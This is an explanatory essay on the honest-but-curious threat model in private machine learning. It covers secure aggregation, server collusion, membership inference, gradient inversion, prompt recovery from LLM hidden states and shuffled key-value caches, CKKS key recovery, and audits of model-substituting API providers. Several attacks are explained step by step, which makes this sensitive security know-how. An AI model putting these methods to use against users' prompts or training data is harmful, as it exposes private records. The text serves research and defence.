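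*Reliability Analysis of Fully Homomorphic Encryption Systems Under Memory Faults* (2025) distinguishes a "public circuit" model, in which the client knows what the server is supposed to compute, from a "private circuit" model, in which the client sees only a black box. A bank could recompute a few scores and compare them with the server's only if it knew the weights, and even then it would need the computing power that it may have wanted to avoid buying. The security proof doesn't help a bank that lacks the weights, because the definition that Zhu and colleagues use treats the weights as the server's input and doesn't require them to match the model that the company advertised.

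Ordinary safeguards against tampering don't suit computation on encrypted data, as *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) explains. A digital signature exposes any change to a message, but the server has to change the encrypted data to do its job.

### Adding up updates without reading them

In federated learning, the server needs only the sum of the clients' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how much a single update can reveal with a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Such a network often has weights that change only if the user has typed a particular word, so a server could tell which words a user had recently typed by checking which weights changed.

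Their solution, secure aggregation, hides each update behind masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose banks A, B and C have the updates 3, 10 and 6, again modulo 32. A and B agree on the mask 9, A and C on 14, and B and C on 21. In each pair, the first bank adds the mask and the second subtracts it:

- A sends 3 + 9 + 14 = 26.
- B sends 10 − 9 + 21 = 22.
- C sends 6 − 14 − 21 = −29, which wraps round to 3.

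The server adds 26, 22 and 3 and gets 51, which wraps round to 19, the correct sum. A real update has one number for each weight, so each pair agrees on one short secret and expands it into a mask for the whole update.

Phones can lose their connection. If C disappears before sending anything, the server has 26 + 22 = 16 (mod 32), which still contains the masks 14 and 21. To prepare for this, every client splits its masking secrets among the others at the start. If C drops out, the server collects pieces from enough of the other clients to rebuild C's masks, then removes them to get 13, the sum for A and B.

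But C's message may just be late. If it arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server can compute 3 + 14 + 21 = 6 and read C's update. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that this version is insecure even against an honest-but-curious server, which has only followed the instructions and kept what it received.

The protocol therefore gives each client a second, private mask, which the client also splits among the others. With a private mask of 12, C sends 15 instead of 3. The server may request the pieces of C's pairwise masks if C dropped out, or the pieces of C's private mask if C is still there. Honest clients never hand over both. If the server declares C missing and the message then arrives, the server can work out at most C's value plus its private mask, 6 + 12 = 18.

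The clients still have to trust the server about who dropped out. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) explicitly states the assumption that the server is honest and consistent about this. A dishonest server could tell some clients that a client has dropped out and others that it is still there, and try to collect both kinds of pieces. Bonawitz and colleagues would counter this by requiring pieces from two thirds of the clients instead of just over half, or from four fifths if the server can also read the memory of some clients. The round then fails unless that many clients stay to the end. Recent theoretical work still gives the server this role. In the scheme of *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026), the server broadcasts the list of missing users to everyone.

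The server usually has other duties that it could abuse. Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, built a system in which hospitals train a shared model on recordings of brain activity. To reduce communication, each hospital exchanges masks with only a few neighbours. In the basic version, the server chooses the neighbours, passes on their keys, decides whose updates arrived in time and announces the sum. If the server chose only its own accomplices as a hospital's neighbours, it would know all of that hospital's pairwise masks, and it could obtain the private mask through the protocol's normal steps.

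The server's role in passing on keys is just as sensitive. If it replaced the clients' keys with its own, each client would unknowingly agree on its masks with the server. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk because phones usually have no independent way to recognise one another. They argue that the code for this step is small enough for outsiders to audit.

All these precautions concern privacy, but the server could also announce a false result, such as 25 instead of 19. Behnia, Chow and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Machine Learning* that nobody could detect this under most earlier protocols.

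*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) proves that a protocol needs an honest server whenever clients decrypt what the server gives them. The paper's own protocol lets several organisations adapt a public model to their own data without any of them seeing the result. The trained part of the model exists only in encrypted form, and each client holds a piece of the decryption key. When someone submits a query, the server computes an encrypted answer and a group of clients decrypts it for that person. The server could instead give the clients a row of the model's secret weights, and they could not tell the difference. The threat model therefore covers clients that cheat and a server that is curious, but not a server that cheats.

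### The assumption that servers don't collude

Protocols with two servers also assume that the servers don't share their pieces of the data with each other outside the protocol. If server 1 tells server 2 that its piece of x is 20, server 2 can add its own piece, 15, to get 35, which is 3 modulo 32. The pieces 9 and 28 reveal the company's weight in the same way. The result wouldn't expose the leak, because the servers could still do every calculation correctly and give the bank the right score.

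The honest-but-curious assumption does not rule out collusion, since such a party may do almost anything with what it sees, so designers have to exclude collusion separately. Ma and colleagues assume that an honest-but-curious adversary controls at most one of the two servers. *P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that searches a private document collection for passages to add to a user's prompt, specifies that the servers share nothing beyond what the protocol requires. The assumption is easier to believe with more servers. In *STR*, any number of servers can split the data, which stays secret as long as one of them does not collude.

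Ming and colleagues justify the assumption that the two servers won't collude with a list of reasons from a 2011 paper by Microsoft researchers. Collusion may be physically impossible, too expensive, illegal or against the servers' business interests, and criminals who break into the two servers separately may be unable to coordinate. These reasons depend on who owns the servers, and they have little force if the company rents both from the same cloud provider. Some real products try to keep the parties independent by design. Ming and colleagues mention that the messaging service Signal uses secure hardware from different manufacturers in its recovery system, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, makes the user's own device one of the two parties.

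A dealer also has to stay out of any collusion. Ming and colleagues suggest that the owner of the documents could act as the dealer, and they assume that this owner is honest. They need this assumption because the owner would know the masks on users' prompts and could read the prompts if even one server passed on the opened values.

The assumption that the parties don't collude hardly matters if the client is one of the two computing parties, as in *SecMoE*, since a client that passed its pieces to the server would only expose its own data. But the client has to stay online and exchange a lot of data. *Impala* (Choi, Reagen and colleagues, 2022) reduced the client's traffic by a factor of more than 3,500 by having a proxy server do this work. The client's privacy then depends on the proxy and the cloud provider not colluding.

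In secure aggregation, clients can collude with the server to expose another client's update. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 3, 10 and 6, and the server sees only the total, 19. If A and B tell the server their updates, it can subtract them from the total to get C's. The security definition in *The Threat Model for Federated Aggregation*, an online textbook chapter from TU Berlin, therefore limits how many clients may collude with the server. It guarantees only that the colluding group learns no more about the other clients' updates than the sum reveals.

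## How much can a party learn without breaking any rule?

Under the honest-but-curious definition, a party may learn whatever the agreed result reveals, which can be a great deal. Many systems also fail to hide private data in the messages the parties exchange while computing that result.

*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) presents a protocol that would let competing banks train a fraud detector together. The protocol guarantees that nobody learns more about another bank's update than the combined update implicitly reveals, but it doesn't limit what the combined update reveals. In an extreme case, the bank and the company could agree to compute a function whose output is the full list of loan records. A protocol that sent the company the list would then be perfectly secure, because the simulator receives the output and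 can copy the list into its imitation.

### What a finished model reveals

Nobody would agree to compute that function, but a trained model can reveal some of the same records. Its weights depend on all the training data, and the model usually fits that data better than new data. Membership inference uses this difference to find out whether a particular record was in the training set.

Suppose an attacker knows the details of a woman who repaid a loan. The attacker wants to find out whether the bank trained its classifier on her record. The classifier gives her a 0.97 chance of repayment. The attacker trains several similar classifiers without her record, and they give her about 0.80. The difference suggests that the bank used her record. If the bank trained the classifier only on customers in a debt-relief scheme, the attacker can also infer that she was in the scheme.

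Large models can also memorise whole passages. In 2020, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and picked out the passages to which the model gave unusually high probabilities. Hundreds of them were word-for-word copies of training text, some with people's names and contact details.

A simulation proof can't rule out either attack, because both start from the finished model, which the simulator also receives. Both attacks would work just as well if a trusted party had done the training in private. Sharma and Chen note that most confidential training methods assume that whoever receives the model is trustworthy. Some of the methods they surveyed also leave the finished model unprotected, so a curious cloud provider could attack it too.

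### Differential privacy

The usual defence is to make the result depend very little on any one person. A randomised training algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In other words, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. (Many practical methods use a looser version that adds a tiny constant, δ, to the right side.)

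The number ε limits how much an attacker can learn about membership. If the attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that the woman's record was in the data or not, then after seeing the model the attacker can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure that it was. With ε = 0.1 this limit is 52.5%, so the model is nearly useless as evidence. With ε = 1 it is 73%, and with ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which is hardly worth having as a worst-case guarantee. If the bank releases ten models trained on the same records, each with ε = 1, the values add up, and the guarantee for all ten together is only ε = 10.

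To train a model with differential privacy, a developer usually limits how much each record can shift the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the total. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially if there is little data. It also doesn't hide the records from whoever does the training. Sharma and Chen therefore treat differential privacy as protection against a different threat, an untrusted user of the data or model. A bank that worries about both the company training the model and the model's eventual users needs both kinds of protection.

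Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about groups. If people in one town often default, the classifier can learn this and apply it to a resident whose record was never in the data.

### Reading a training example out of an update

In basic federated learning, a server that does nothing but read the banks' updates can sometimes work out the records behind them.

The simplest case is a single neuron that computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the x's are an applicant's details. Training measures the error of the prediction with a number called the loss, ℓ, and calculates how fast ℓ changes with each weight. These rates of change make up the gradient. Raising w₁ by a small amount raises z by x₁ times that amount, while raising b raises z by the amount itself. The chain rule therefore gives

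∂ℓ/∂wᵢ = (∂ℓ/∂z) · xᵢ and ∂ℓ/∂b = ∂ℓ/∂z

The gradient for the weights is thus the applicant's details, all multiplied by the same number, and the gradient for the bias is that number. Dividing one by the other recovers the details:

xᵢ = (∂ℓ/∂wᵢ) / (∂ℓ/∂b)

Suppose the applicant is 35, earns 40,000 and wants to borrow 20,000, which the bank scales to 3.5, 4 and 2. The model gives a 0.7 chance of repayment, and the applicant did repay. With the usual loss for such classifiers, ∂ℓ/∂z is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The gradient is −1.05, −1.2 and −0.6 for the weights and −0.3 for the bias, so the server divides and gets 3.5, 4 and 2. The minus sign also tells it that the applicant repaid. (The bank actually sends the gradient multiplied by a step size, but this cancels in the division.)

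An update normally covers many records, so the server sees a sum of such multiples. A layer with many neurons gives the server many mixtures of the same records, which may be enough to separate them. If only one record makes a ReLU neuron's total positive, that neuron's gradient comes from that record alone.

In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that a server can recover images and sentences from the gradients of small batches without this algebra. The server starts with a random input, calculates the gradient it would produce, and keeps adjusting the input until its gradient matches the one the server received.

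Language models can be easier targets because their inputs come from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. When a layer with 4,096 inputs processes a text of 512 tokens, its gradient is made up of mixtures of only 512 lists of numbers, one for each token. In the first layer of many models, each list depends only on the token. The server can therefore check which tokens in the vocabulary have lists that could have been part of the mixtures, and almost none will fit by accident. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier gradient attacks that recovered the tokens of training texts up to 512 tokens long, on models with up to seven billion weights.

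Secure aggregation prevents the server from taking updates apart one at a time. But the sum is part of the agreed result, and if few clients contribute to it, it may still reveal a good deal. (A server that also tampers with the model can extract more, but it is then no longer honest-but-curious.)

### Recovering a prompt from a half-finished calculation

Running a large language model under encryption is slow, so some systems send the server unencrypted intermediate results instead. The client's device runs the first few layers and sends their output to a server that runs the rest. This output has one list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. In Llama-3-8B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, which look meaningless to a person.

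*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) shows that an honest-but-curious party with the model's weights, which anyone can download for many models, can recover prompts almost perfectly from hidden states. The attack works because most language models process text from left to right, so the first hidden state depends only on the first token, the second on the first two, and so on.

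The attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through the same layers and keeps the token whose hidden state matches the first hidden state it received. It then tries every possible second token after that token, and continues to the end of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, recovering a 50-token prompt this way takes at most 6.4 million trials, whereas trying every possible prompt would take 128,000⁵⁰.

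Rounding differs slightly between machines, so the attacker accepts a near match. The attacker also uses a language model to suggest likely tokens first, which cuts the average to about 100 trials per token and the whole attack to about two minutes. Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, at six layers in each of two models. They recovered every prompt exactly from Gemma-2-2B and 99.7% to 100% of them from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer.

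Dong and colleagues recovered much longer prompts by adjusting a guessed input until its hidden states matched those of the real prompt. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, they reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with a score of 86.88 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong tokens. They tested six models with between 7 and 70 billion weights.

Sending the output of a later layer helps somewhat. On short prompts to a 32-layer Llama-2 model, the same score fell from 88 at layer 2 to 56 at the last layer. But the client would have to run all the earlier layers itself, which defeats the purpose of outsourcing. Dong and colleagues add that the danger extends beyond split models. Some safety auditors monitor a model's hidden states for signs of false answers or misuse, and an honest-but-curious auditor could store those states and reconstruct what users wrote.

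The attacker can recover prompts without the client's part of the model. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, assume the server can send its own prompts, like any other user. It records the resulting hidden states and trains a classifier to identify each token from its hidden state. This works because a hidden state depends far more on its own token than on earlier ones. When Luo and colleagues changed "dog" to "cat" in a sentence, the hidden state at that position changed much more than the hidden states after it.

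With unlimited queries, they recovered more than 90% of tokens in most tests, on models including Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5. With few queries and no sample texts, they usually recovered more than half.

A defence that adds a learned disturbance to the hidden states can work against the attacker it was trained against but fail against a new one. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026) trained such a defence against a simulated attacker until the attacker recovered only about 50% of tokens. A new attacker, trained afterwards on the disturbed states, recovered more than 85%. The disturbance had removed no information, because it was a fixed function of the hidden state that could in principle be undone.

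Their own defence compresses each hidden state into a much shorter list of numbers, which loses information. It reduced the recovery of sensitive tokens, such as medical terms, by 15% to 35% and added less than 9% to the running time. An attacker can still recover much of the prompt. They also prove that the server can't learn more about the next word than about the prompt, so a client that wants useful predictions has to reveal something about its prompt.

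### Shuffling the numbers

Other systems combine secret sharing with shuffling. Functions such as ReLU are slow to compute on shared numbers, so the parties shuffle the numbers and reveal them to one party, which computes the function in the ordinary way. *PermLLM* (2024) used this to speed up private inference on a model with over six billion weights. The argument for its security is that the numbers have too many possible orders for that party to guess the right one. Even 16 items can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and a hidden state has thousands of numbers.

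An attacker can identify a token from shuffled numbers without recovering their original order. Shuffling 3, −1 and 7 might give 7, 3 and −1, but both lists become −1, 3 and 7 when sorted. The attacker can therefore guess a token, sort the numbers it would produce, and compare them with the sorted numbers in the message. Thomas and colleagues extended their attack to three kinds of shuffling, including the kind in *PermLLM*, and found it nearly perfect against all of them.

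In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) broke KV-Cloak, a more elaborate scheme designed to protect the key-value cache. This cache stores lists of numbers for earlier tokens so that a language model doesn't have to recompute them. KV-Cloak divides the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. It shuffles each block's rows into a new order, adds a marker to one row, and mixes everything using secret settings that are the same for every block.

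The attacker submits a prompt that repeats one token many times. All 16 rows of a block are then identical, so shuffling them has no effect, and only the position of the marker changes. The block therefore has 16 possible versions instead of 21 trillion. The attacker collects all 16, works out the secret settings from the differences between them, and removes the protection from other users' blocks. It then looks up which token of the public model would have produced each row.

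In 100 trials with different secret settings, a probe of 2,048 tokens was always long enough. Yi and colleagues then recovered every token in the complete 16-token blocks of 3,000 real prompts, on models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights (for the largest, they ran only the first layer). This didn't reveal the order of the tokens within each block, so they inferred it with a language model. In another test, they used the unordered tokens to pick a password, card number or similar secret out of 100 candidates, and were right 97.5% of the time.

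This attacker needs to read the protected cache and submit a probe prompt of its own under the same settings as the victim's. When Yi and colleagues changed the settings without repeating the probe, recovery fell to 0.4%. It is debatable whether someone who writes a prompt only to calibrate an attack is still honest-but-curious. The definition assumes that parties use their real inputs, but a service that accepts any prompt has no rule against a calibration prompt.

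Random masks are safer than shuffling if they hide every number and are never reused. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt in a sealed-off virtual machine and send only masked numbers to the cloud's processors. They report that known attacks recovered 1.34% of tokens on average, compared with over 97.5% without the masks.

A new attack might do better. As the paper describes them, the masks are random combinations of a fixed set of lists of numbers that the cloud also holds, and there are fewer of these lists than there are numbers in a hidden state. The cloud could therefore look for combinations of the hidden state's numbers in which the mask always cancels out. If no other masking hides the values of these combinations, the cloud could compare them with the values each token would produce.

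### Approximate results that expose the key

Homomorphic encryption hides the intermediate results too, but with the CKKS scheme, someone who sees encrypted results together with their decrypted values can work out the secret key. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio discovered this attack in 2020 and published it in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021).

A simplified version of the scheme has a secret key s, which is a list of numbers. To encrypt a message m, the client picks a random list a and a small random error e, and computes

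b = ⟨a, s⟩ + m + e (mod q)

where ⟨a, s⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The encrypted message is the pair (a, b). The error is essential. Without it, anyone who knew a few messages could subtract them and solve ordinary linear equations for s.

Most homomorphic schemes round the error away during decryption. CKKS leaves it in and returns m + e, because machine learning can usually tolerate small inaccuracies. But anyone who has both b and m + e can subtract one from the other to get ⟨a, s⟩ exactly.

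Suppose q = 32 and the key is (3, 5). The client encrypts 10 with a = (2, 7) and an error of 1, which gives b = 41 + 10 + 1 = 20 (mod 32). It decrypts this to 11 and shows someone the result. That person subtracts 11 from 20 and learns that 2s₁ + 7s₂ = 9 (mod 32). If a second result gives s₁ + 4s₂ = 23 (mod 32), the two equations have only one solution, (3, 5).

Real keys have thousands of entries, but because of the structure of CKKS, one result is often enough to recover the key. Li and Micciancio attacked computations of variance and other common functions in the main open-source libraries. They recovered the key in nearly all settings, often within seconds. The attack failed only in a few extreme settings, where further rounding made the result less precise.

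The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, and its security proof was valid. The proof used a standard definition, IND-CPA, in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one and tries to tell which it is. The attacker never sees a decrypted result. With an exact scheme, seeing the result would tell the attacker nothing new, since an attacker who knows the inputs and the computation can work it out anyway. With an approximate scheme like CKKS, the result also contains an error that the attacker can't work out without the key.

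Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D. Under it, the attacker can also choose computations and see their decrypted results, as long as the exact results would be the same for either choice of messages.

The attack doesn't affect a bank that keeps its decrypted scores to itself. *Making CKKS More Secure*, by developers of the OpenFHE library, explains that the danger arises when someone publishes results or shares them with people who aren't fully trusted. Suppose several banks encrypt their records under one key and a server trains a model on all the records. If one bank receives the decrypted model and can also see the encrypted version, it may be able to recover the key and read the other banks' records. In private inference, the bank would run a similar risk if it sent exact scores back to the company, perhaps to report errors.

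The main countermeasure is to add fresh random noise to each decrypted result before showing it to anyone. The libraries quickly adopted versions of this, but without a proof that they added enough. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022) prove that noise based on the largest possible error achieves IND-CPA-D. They treat the error as private information that the noise must hide. For typical settings they recommend about 45 bits of noise, which covers roughly the last 45 binary digits of the result, and they show that much less would not be enough.

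Noise based on the usual error is much smaller than noise based on the worst case, but Guo, Nabokov and colleagues recovered keys from systems that used it (*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*). Someone who repeats a query can also average the noise away, as Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge about their own system, which adds noise whenever a client decrypts an answer.

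Library users still have to turn on the full protection. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) uses OpenFHE's default mode, assumes honest-but-curious parties, and states that it does not claim IND-CPA-D security. It recommends adding the extra noise for anyone who shares decrypted results with a party that can also see the encrypted ones.

### Lengths, counts and traffic

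A protocol that hides every number usually still reveals how many numbers there are. The honest-but-curious definition allows this because it only requires security for inputs of equal length. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, list several kinds of metadata that leak this way, including input length, batch size and traffic volume. They found that some earlier papers model these leaks formally, some treat them as out of scope and some don't mention them.

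The loan company could count the bank's encrypted requests and learn how many people apply each day, or notice a sudden rise before the bank announces its results. The bank could hide this by sending a fixed number of requests a day, some of them fake. Similarly, a user of a language model could pad every prompt to the same length to hide its real length. In both cases the client pays for computation it doesn't need.

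## What does the model assume about the developer, and on what grounds?

To write the honest-but-curious assumption into the contract with the loan company, the bank's lawyers would need a list of duties, and the definition doesn't include all of them.

| The company must | If it doesn't | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agreed program in full, on the bank's records and nothing else | The bank gets a classifier that learned from other data, or less training than it paid for | The definition |
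| Draw its random coins as the protocol prescribes | The company can hide a backdoor in the starting weights or break some of the cryptography | The definition |
| Use the model it promised | A cheaper or worse model decides on the applicants | The definition if the protocol names the model, otherwise only the contract |
| Return the true result | The bank accepts or rejects the wrong people | The definition |
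| Pool nothing with the other parties | Together, the parties can read the applicants' details | A separate assumption that nobody colludes |
| Gain nothing from memory, timing or logs outside the protocol | The company learns details that the cryptography should have hidden | A separate assumption that the protocol's description covers everything the company sees |

The duty to use the bank's records "and nothing else" also rules out extra runs of the protocol. If the company trained on encrypted records but secretly repeated the protocol on one borrower's record alone, the resulting model could reveal a good deal about that borrower. Sharma and Chen mention a design that guards against this, and others that consider a provider who inserts records it created. Such a provider is more active than an honest-but-curious one, but the designers still assume that it leaves the data and the finished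 model intact.

The duty to use the promised model is weaker than it looks, because the company can supply any weights, however poor, and still meet the definition. The lawyers could prevent this by having the company publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights and writing the fingerprint into the protocol. An honest-but-curious company would then have to use those weights, although the bank still couldn't check that it did.

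The last duty describes a limit of the security proof, since nobody can promise not to notice things. The proof covers only what is in the company's view, and information can leak in other ways. For instance, the bank's software might take longer to respond for some applicants than for others, or include unencrypted details in an error report that it sends to the company. If both servers in a two-server design run on the same physical machine, one may be able to read the other's memory.

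### What the company may keep

None of these duties stops the company from keeping its view forever and studying it. A promise to delete the bank's files after 90 days is a useful contract term, but it is not part of the honest-but-curious model.

Storage matters because most encryption is secure only against attacks that finish in a reasonable time. If someone finds a much faster attack in twenty years, a company that kept the bank's encrypted records can then read them. Secret sharing is safer in this respect because a single piece of a number reveals nothing, however much computing power its holder has.

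If the company trains on readable data, the threat model gives the bank no confidentiality. The company received the loan records as messages, so they are part of its view. It may read every borrower's file and still count as honest-but-curious, and only the contract and data-protection law restrict such reading. The bank can assume only that the company does the agreed training and delivers the result.

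### A company is many people

The definition treats the company as a single party, but many people may be able to read its files or change its code, including employees, subcontractors and anyone who breaks in. Sharma and Chen point to insider attacks and outside breaches at cloud providers, and note that designs for private training usually assume secure infrastructure to exclude outside attackers from the analysis.

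An intruder who only reads the company's files learns at most what the company itself could have learned, and a secure protocol already limits that. This is an advantage of assuming that the company is curious, because the bank doesn't have to trust everyone who can look at the files.

If an intruder or employee changes the training code, the company as a whole has departed from the protocol, even if its managers know nothing about it. Suppose 50 people can change the code, and each is 99.9% likely to leave it alone for the length of the contract. If they act independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. A bank that is almost certain of each individual should still allow for about a 5% chance that someone interferes.

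Subcontractors can also undermine the assumption that nobody colludes. If two rival companies run the two servers but hire the same firm to maintain them, that firm may be able to read both halves of every number.

### When there is no specification

A bank that hires a company for its expertise can't write the instructions that an honest company would follow. The contract might ask for "a classifier that predicts repayment" and leave the company to choose the type of model, which details to use, how long to train and much else. Almost anything the company does would then comply with the contract, so it is unclear what calling the company honest would mean.

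Developers often train a network several times from different random starting weights and keep the best result. This is sensible engineering if the contract requires only a good classifier, but it breaks a protocol that specifies a single run, because the developer has in effect chosen its random values. The same freedom would let the developer choose starting weights that hide a backdoor.

Even with a finished model, people can disagree about what counts as running it honestly. The provider of a language model decides how much randomness to use when picking each word, whether to discourage repetition, and whether to add its own instructions to the user's prompt. Most providers don't document these choices. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. To avoid accusing honest providers, it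 counts a provider as honest if its answers could have come from the named model under at least one of a list of legitimate configurations, 16 to 19 in each experiment. The list has to include settings that discourage repetition, because without them the model developer's own service would fail the test.

Another approach is to specify the result instead of the work. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023), a system for private inference, requires the server's model to reach an agreed accuracy threshold, which the usual definitions do not. The client checks this by mixing in samples whose answers it already knows. The bank could write a similar threshold into its contract without knowing anything about neural networks. But the check measures only accuracy, so the classifier with a backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' story would pass.

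### Why researchers accept the assumption

The usual reason for this assumption is cost, as Jagielski and colleagues noted of private training. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) gives the same reason for private inference.

Das and colleagues examined 62 systems for private inference with Transformers (the type of neural network behind modern language models), published between 2022 and 2026. In 55 of them, the designers assumed honest-but-curious parties. Only four systems addressed malicious parties, and three were unclear. As a check, a language model classified the papers without access to the human reader's classifications. The two sets matched on 87% to 98% of entries in the most important categories, including this one.

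Even under the weaker assumption, private inference lags far behind ordinary use. The largest model in the audit that ran under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record unbroken since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. Das and colleagues did not count two larger models, one with 16.4 billion weights that uses only about 2.8 billion for each token, and one with 70 billion weights that its designers encrypted only in part. They project that a fully protected 70-billion-weight model would take between about two minutes and several hours to generate a single token. This helps explain why designers hesitate to have the parties check each other's work, which would require still more computation.

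The extra resources that stronger protocols need explain why researchers make the assumption, but they give the bank no reason to believe it. The same is true of the argument that an honest-but-curious protocol is a first step towards a stronger one. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson worked this way in 1987, and people still do. *Fusion* turns an existing honest-but-curious protocol into one that catches a cheating server. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) adds protection against cheating clients to Delphi, an honest-but-curious system, but needs roughly 15 times the resources. An honest-but-curious protocol helps the bank in this way only if someone goes on to strengthen it, and the count of four systems out of 62 suggests that few people do.

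Reputation, audits and law are the only grounds that concern how the company will behave. In their smart-meter example, Paverd and colleagues argue that regulation, audits, oversight and the desire to protect its reputation restrain the energy company, even if it is curious about its customers.

The *Muse* paper applies the same reasoning to private inference and reaches a different conclusion about each side. As Fang and colleagues summarise it, companies that host models can reasonably be treated as honest-but-curious because they have reputations to lose, but clients come from everywhere and some may be attackers. Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed that in several private inference protocols, a client who breaks the rules can recover all of the server's weights with far fewer queries than the best attacks that use only the model's answers.

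Dong, Weng and colleagues take the opposite view. They see "no reason to believe" that the assumption will always hold for servers. A server might return random answers, or follow the protocol exactly but use a poor model, and they give the example of a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis. Their threat model therefore assumes a malicious server and an honest-but-curious client, the reverse of *Muse*.

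The two sides disagree partly because they have different servers in mind. A reputation restrains a company only if customers know who it is, it wants to keep their business, and it thinks somebody would notice if it cheated. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since some ways of cheating carry almost no risk of detection.

### Providers with a reputation to lose

The best evidence about real conduct comes from ordinary hosted language models. Customers' software sends readable prompts to the provider through a connection called an API, and the provider states which model will answer. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the model's name is only a claim, with no cryptographic evidence behind it. Many customers also have no practical alternative to a hosted service. Running the open model Kimi K2 with long prompts, for example, requires at least 16 high-end graphics processors, according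 to its official guide.

A provider can save money by quantising the model, or storing each weight with fewer bits. The model then needs less memory and often runs faster, but its answers change slightly and may get worse. Replacing the model with a smaller one saves more. In either case the customer sees only the output text, not the model that produced it.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to check whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run the original, send the same prompts to the provider, and compare the answers. Language models choose words partly at random, so even two answers from the same model to the same prompt usually differ. The auditor therefore looks at how often pairs of answers have the same character in the same position.

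Suppose that two answers from the original model agree at 120 positions on average, two answers from the provider agree at 140, and one answer from each agrees with the other at 100. Before scaling, the distance between the two sources is

120 + 140 − 2 × 100 = 60

If the provider ran the original model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero. The auditor then works out how large a distance could arise by chance. In simulations on models with known changes, a version of this test using ten answers per prompt detected the change 77.4% of the time (the median across different changes).

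In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies, for a total of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). To be fair to providers, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version. They flagged 11. Every endpoint at Perplexity and some at Amazon failed, while all those at Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. Only two of the nine companies had told customers about any optimisation that changes the answers.

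Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of a Llama model with eight billion parameters differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, did. Perplexity's version gave less varied answers than the original, which a different randomness setting could explain, so the result doesn't prove that Perplexity used another model.

Two years later, results for DeepSeek's models were similar. *Ventor-QTest* compared six other companies' endpoints with DeepSeek's own service by sending each of 12 fixed texts 50 times and counting the answers. According to the Chinese technology outlet 科技行者, in *你花钱买的AI模型，真的是你以为的那个模型吗* (2026), DeepSeek's own service scored −0.0007 on a scale where a perfect match scores about zero, and the six others scored between 0.12 and 0.57. All six differences were statistically significant. The smallest was for an endpoint that openly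 advertised reduced, 8-bit precision, so a provider's silence about quantisation is no sign that its service is closer to the original.

*API-TAIL* offers evidence in the providers' favour. The test scores how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it, adjusts for settings that make all the answers more or less surprising, and then counts the answers that still look out of place. On 26 endpoints serving the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, it raised an alarm in no more than 6.9% of simulated audits. In 13 of 16 experiments in which a cheaper model wrote a tenth of the answers, it raised an alarm at least 69% of the time. The test would probably have flagged providers that made such substitutions on a large scale.

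But TokenRhythm's researchers chose those 26 endpoints because they already looked honest. They had excluded ten others that used roughly 4-bit weights, added their own instructions to prompts, or ignored the customer's randomness setting. The result is therefore reassuring about providers whose documentation and basic behaviour show nothing unusual, but it doesn't show how common such providers are.

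### Resellers with little to lose

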